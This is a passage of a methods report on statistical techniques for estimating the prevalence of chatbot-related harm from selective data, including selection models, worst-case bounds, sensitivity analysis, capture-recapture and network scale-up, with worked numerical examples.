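a person donates if xγ + zδ + u > 0

a person comes to harm if xβ + ε > 0

Recorded characteristics, such as age, are in x. Everything unrecorded is in u and ε, which the standard model assumes follow a joint normal distribution. If u and ε are positively correlated, people who are unusually willing to donate are also unusually likely to have come to harm, and the model lowers its estimate for everyone else. The variable z has to affect donation but not harm, because the model estimates harm among reluctant people from those who take part because of z.

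Researchers could offer a small payment to a randomly chosen half of a random sample of users and a large payment to the other half. The payment size would serve as z.

| | Small payment | Large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Donate a log | 10% | 30% |
| Donors who came to harm | 4% | 2% |
| Harmed donors as a share of everyone invited | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The large payment brought in an extra 20% of the people invited. The number of harmed donors rose by 0.2% of the people invited, so about 1% of the extra donors had been harmed. Harm was rarer among the more reluctant donors. A Heckman model extends this pattern to the 70% who refused even the large payment, and estimates a population rate of about 0.7%. If those 70% had instead been harmed at the same 1% rate as the extra donors, the population rate would be 1.3%. The data can't show which estimate is right, because nobody in that 70% donated.

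HIV researchers have used such models extensively because many people refuse to be tested. In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, z is the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take a test, but the interviewer's identity should be unrelated to whether the person has HIV.

*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* compares this approach with one that uses a gift voucher for food. Among the women who took a test, 27% had HIV. The model with vouchers raised the estimate to 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 42%, and replacing the normal distribution with a different distribution raised it to 39%. An uncertainty of several percentage points may be tolerable for a condition that affects a quarter of the population, but it is far larger than the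 rate of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users.

Incentives also have to change participation substantially. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), researchers randomly varied payments and reminders for a survey of academics. The response rate was 1.9% without either and about 4.5% with payments and two reminders. Even with both, over 95% of the people invited didn't answer, so an estimate of the population rate would depend almost entirely on extrapolation.

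#### An application to AI companions

*The Rise of AI Companions* applies a Heckman model to chatbot logs. Of 1,131 Character.AI users who took the survey, 237 donated chats. The model predicts donation from gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the service. All four variables are also in the equation for well-being, so none is used only to predict donation. The correction therefore depends on the assumption that the error terms are normally distributed.

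In the donated chats, a larger share of companionship conversations was associated with lower well-being, and the estimate is reasonably precise (−0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). The model's baseline level of well-being is much less certain, with an interval from 0.61 to 6.71. That is about 12 times as wide as the interval in the corresponding model of the whole survey (4.31 to 4.83), and the smaller sample explains only a factor of about two. Because a harm rate is a level rather than an association, this approach would probably have estimated one very poorly.

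Even the direction of the bias is partly unclear. The study's supplementary text says that donors used chatbots more intensively than other participants, but its regression table shows the opposite.

Donors received a $20 bonus. Offering randomly chosen people $5 or $50 instead would have supplied the missing variable, one that affects whether people donate but not whether they were harmed. But a larger payment might tempt people to invent harm, so researchers would have to judge harm from the logs rather than from donors' claims.

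The wording of the request is a cheaper candidate for z. In *Me Among Us* (Chen and Pino, 2026), the donation rate was 62.5%, 87.5% or 37.5%, depending on how the request was framed. These rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests very small groups. Framing made no difference in Keusch and colleagues' much larger experiment.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed reporting every rate that is compatible with the data, without assuming anything about the people who are missing. If a share a of the population takes part and a share q of the participants came to harm, then

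aq ≤ p ≤ aq + (1 − a)

The lower bound on the population rate of harm is the rate if nobody outside the sample was harmed, and the upper bound is the rate if everybody outside it was. If 5% of users take part and 4% of those participants were harmed, the population rate is between 0.2% and 95.2%. The width of this range always equals the share of users who did not take part, so adding participants narrows it only if they make up a larger share of the population.

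Bounds are useful when few people are missing and the outcome is common. The worst-case bound of 23% to 46% for chatbot use among the Essen clinic's patients is informative because 77% of them answered. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, even a survey with 99% participation couldn't rule out a rate 100 times as high.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Assuming that non-participants were harmed no more often than participants lowers the upper bound in the example from 95.2% to 4%. This assumption is plausible for most people who ignore a public appeal for victims, since they probably have nothing to report, but less plausible for harms that stop people from responding, such as death or a continuing delusion.

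Mengesha and colleagues treat the cases in incident databases as a lower bound on total harm. This is reasonable for documented bad replies. But the number of cases is a lower bound on attributable harm only if the chatbot contributed to every one of them.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis estimates the harm rate under a range of plausible assumptions about selection, rather than relying on one guess. If 4% of donors were harmed, the selection formula gives a population rate of 7.7% at a selection ratio of 0.5 and 0.08% at a ratio of 50.

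The range is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing it. One measured value comes from Claude conversations that users rated, where signs that a user had adopted a false belief were roughly 20 times as common as in ordinary traffic. But pressing a button under a reply is a very different decision from sending months of private logs to a university. An analyst who used this ratio would need a wide margin on both sides and a separate range for each type of harm.

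Researchers can also calculate how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If 4% of donors were harmed, the population rate is below 1 in 1,000 only if harmed users were more than about 42 times as likely to donate as unharmed users. A reader who thinks this ratio was at most ten can therefore accept that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 without settling on an exact ratio.

*Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) develops similar measures for relationships between variables, such as a link between heavy use and loneliness. It tests them on two datasets for which outside benchmarks show the size of the bias, but no such benchmark exists yet for chatbot harm.

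Mengesha and colleagues provide the closest example for AI harm. They gave their estimates for 2024 and 2025 an uncertainty factor of 2 for the number of failures and 1.5 for the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. They then drew thousands of random values from these ranges. In 59% of the draws, conversations about suicide or self-harm became more common while failures per conversation became rarer. In 10%, both increased, and in the rest the trends were too weak to classify.

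These percentages depend heavily on the chosen factors. A factor of 2 seems small for failure counts based on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. But the simulation draws failures and conversations independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated both from the same estimate of user numbers. An error in that estimate would affect both and cancel out of the failure rate, so in this respect the simulation overstates the uncertainty.

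### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between existing lists of cases to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Ecologists developed it by catching, tagging and releasing animals, then counting how many in the next catch had tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that disease surveillance treats each register as a catch. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* reports that researchers widely use the method to count problem drug users because surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups. Surveys also seriously undercount people harmed by chatbots.

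With two lists of n₁ and n₂ cases that share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a support group has a list of 100 cases, journalists have a list of 60, and 12 people are on both. The support group has found 12 of the journalists' 60 cases, or 20%. If it has found the same share of all cases, its 100 cases are 20% of the total, so the total is 500. The two lists contain 148 different people, so about 352 are on neither. Because the overlap is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, roughly 320 to 750, even if chance is the only source of error.

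#### Lists that feed each other

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Support groups and journalists break this assumption whenever they pass cases to each other. Suppose the true total is still 500, but the journalists find only 30 of their 60 cases independently and get the other 30 from the support group. About 6 of the independent cases (20%) will also be on the support group's list, so the overlap is about 36. The estimate becomes 100 × 60 / 36, or about 167, a third of the true total.

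In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call people "precaptured" if one source referred them to another, because their appearance in the second source does not help estimate how many cases remain unseen. The sources of evidence on chatbot harm are linked in this way, since the Human Line Project supplied both the written accounts and many of the donated logs, and journalists referred other log donors.

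Publicity can create the same overlap without a direct referral. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that people who have joined one list connected with welfare or health care are often more willing to join another. A user who has told a reporter what happened may find it easier to tell a researcher.

Differences between cases also push the estimate down. Suppose 100 of the 500 cases are severe and have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 400 are mild and have a 5% chance. Each list then holds about 70 cases, and they share about 26, most of them severe. The formula gives 188, even though neither list influenced the other. Someone who recovered and told nobody has no chance of appearing on any list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

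#### Errors that raise the estimate

Other links between lists make the estimate too high. For example, if lawyers advise their clients not to share logs with researchers, a list of plaintiffs and a list of log donors will overlap too little.

Failing to recognise the same person on two lists has the same effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in wildlife research, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that are never caught again. A chatbot user could likewise be counted as two people after appearing under a real name in a lawsuit and as an anonymous 26-year-old in a medical journal. In the example with 36 shared cases, researchers who recognised only 12 would arrive at 500, which is correct only because two large errors cancel. A plausible result is therefore not evidence that the method has worked.

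#### Using more than two lists

Researchers can allow for some dependence if they have at least three lists, which *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends. Among the studies in that review, only one used three. With lists A, B and C, a standard model estimates the number of people on none of them as

unseen = (ABC × A × B × C) / (AB × AC × BC)

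where ABC is the number on all three lists, AB the number on A and B only, A the number on A alone, and so on. If 4 people are on all three lists, 60, 30 and 20 are on one list each, and 20, 10 and 6 are on two, the model estimates 120 unseen cases. One more person on all three lists would raise that to 150.

The model allows any two lists to be linked, but it assumes that the strength of the link doesn't depend on whether a person is on the remaining list. Jones and colleagues show that referrals often violate this assumption and can seriously bias the estimate. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that researchers can't directly test whether lists are independent or whether people have equal chances of appearing on a list.

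No model can correct a capture–recapture estimate when one list already contains another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a database of aviation accidents, dropped a planned capture–recapture estimate because the database already included two of the lists to be compared. The overlap would have measured only how the data were combined.

AI incident databases come close to this. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined three of them into a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, which is correct for counting incidents, but capture–recapture needs them. Even with the duplicates restored, the overlap would mostly show which stories received wide coverage.

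The numbers for individual harms are also very small. Mengesha and colleagues found three individual cases of suicide or self-harm from 2025 in the OECD's monitor and six in the AI Incident Database. The formula would give a total of 6 if all three were among the six, but 18 if only one was.

Hospitals could supply better lists, one from intake questions and one from searches of clinical notes. The two lists would have to stay separate, because clinicians who can see a patient's answer will tend to copy it into the notes. Researchers could then divide the resulting number of affected patients at those hospitals by the number of patients treated there.

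### Respondent-driven sampling, network scale-up and multipliers

In respondent-driven sampling, researchers ask a few members of a hidden group to recruit others, who then recruit more. People with many contacts in the group are more likely to be invited, so analysts weight each person by one divided by the number of group members they know. Suppose half of a sample of harmed users know ten others each, and 20% of that half went to hospital. The other half know two others each, and 40% of that half went to hospital. The unweighted share of harmed users who went to hospital is 30%, and the weighted share is about 37%.

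Respondent-driven sampling needs a group whose members know one another, as people who inject drugs often do. Most people harmed by a chatbot were alone with their phones, and those who know other victims probably met them through a support group. The method also estimates the makeup of a group, such as the share who went to hospital, but not its size. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012) recommends recording the characteristics of both the people invited and those who accept, and following up with those who refuse. A support group using the method could do both.

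In network scale-up, researchers ask a random sample of the public how many people they know who have been harmed by an AI assistant. The estimated rate is the total number of cases reported divided by the total number of people the respondents know. If 2,000 adults know an average of 600 people each and report 12 cases, the rate is 12 in 1.2 million, or 1 in 100,000. This method needs far fewer respondents than a survey about people's own experience, because each respondent reports on hundreds of people.

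Acquaintances may not know that a user was harmed. If they know about only a quarter of cases, the true rate is four times the estimate. Harmed users may also know fewer people than average, since 84% of the accounts that relatives and friends sent to the Human Line Project describe social isolation. Both problems lower the estimate, while false or mistaken answers raise it. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* takes a similar approach by surveying the blog's readers about people they know. These readers are not a random sample, and those who knew of a case may have been more likely to answer.

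A multiplier estimate divides a count of cases by the share of all cases that should appear in the count. If a health service records 200 admissions linked to chatbots and 21% of harmed users go to hospital, the estimated total is about 950 harmed users. The 21% is roughly the share of the Human Line Project's accounts that mention an admission, and people who contact a support group are probably worse off than most harmed users. If only 2% of harmed users go to hospital, the estimate rises to 10,000.

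Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 4 million failures in 2025 comes from a longer chain of this kind. They started from ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, took the 18% in the United States, scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic, and multiplied by OpenAI's 0.15% and by an estimated failure rate. For December 2025, this gives about 243 million weekly users in the United States. Pew's survey two months later found that only about half of US adults, or 135 million people, used chatbots at all. Including teenagers would explain only some of the difference. The calculation probably double-counts people who use several chatbots. This would inflate the 4 million but not the failure rate, because the same user numbers are in its numerator and denominator.

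### Which method suits which source

None of these methods can turn viral screenshots, press cases or lawsuits into a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases never became public. The Rogan–Gladen correction and stratified sampling are the right tools for handling classifier errors in company traffic, and disproportionality analysis is the right tool for comparing harms within a set of reports. The table shows where the other methods could help and how far researchers appear to have applied them to AI harm by early December 2026.

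| Method | What it needs | Where it could help | Use on AI harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Recorded characteristics that explain who takes part | Recruited logs, surveys, WildChat | Surveys of chatbot use |
| Meng's identity | The true rate from another source | User ratings, if the company also samples its full traffic | None known |
| Selection model | Something random that changes participation, such as payment | Recruited logs | *The Rise of AI Companions*, without such a variable |
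| Worst-case bounds | Very high participation | Questions to every patient at a clinic | Incident counts as a lower bound |
| Sensitivity analysis | A defensible range for the selection ratio | Any sample that includes unharmed users | Mengesha and colleagues, for a trend |
| Capture–recapture | Separate lists and reliable matching of people | Hospital notes and intake questions | None known |
| Respondent-driven sampling | Harmed users who know one another | Describing members of support groups | None known |
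| Network scale-up | A random sample of people who would know about cases | National surveys | A survey of blog readers |
| Multiplier | A complete count and the share of cases it should contain | Hospital admissions | Mengesha and colleagues, for failures |
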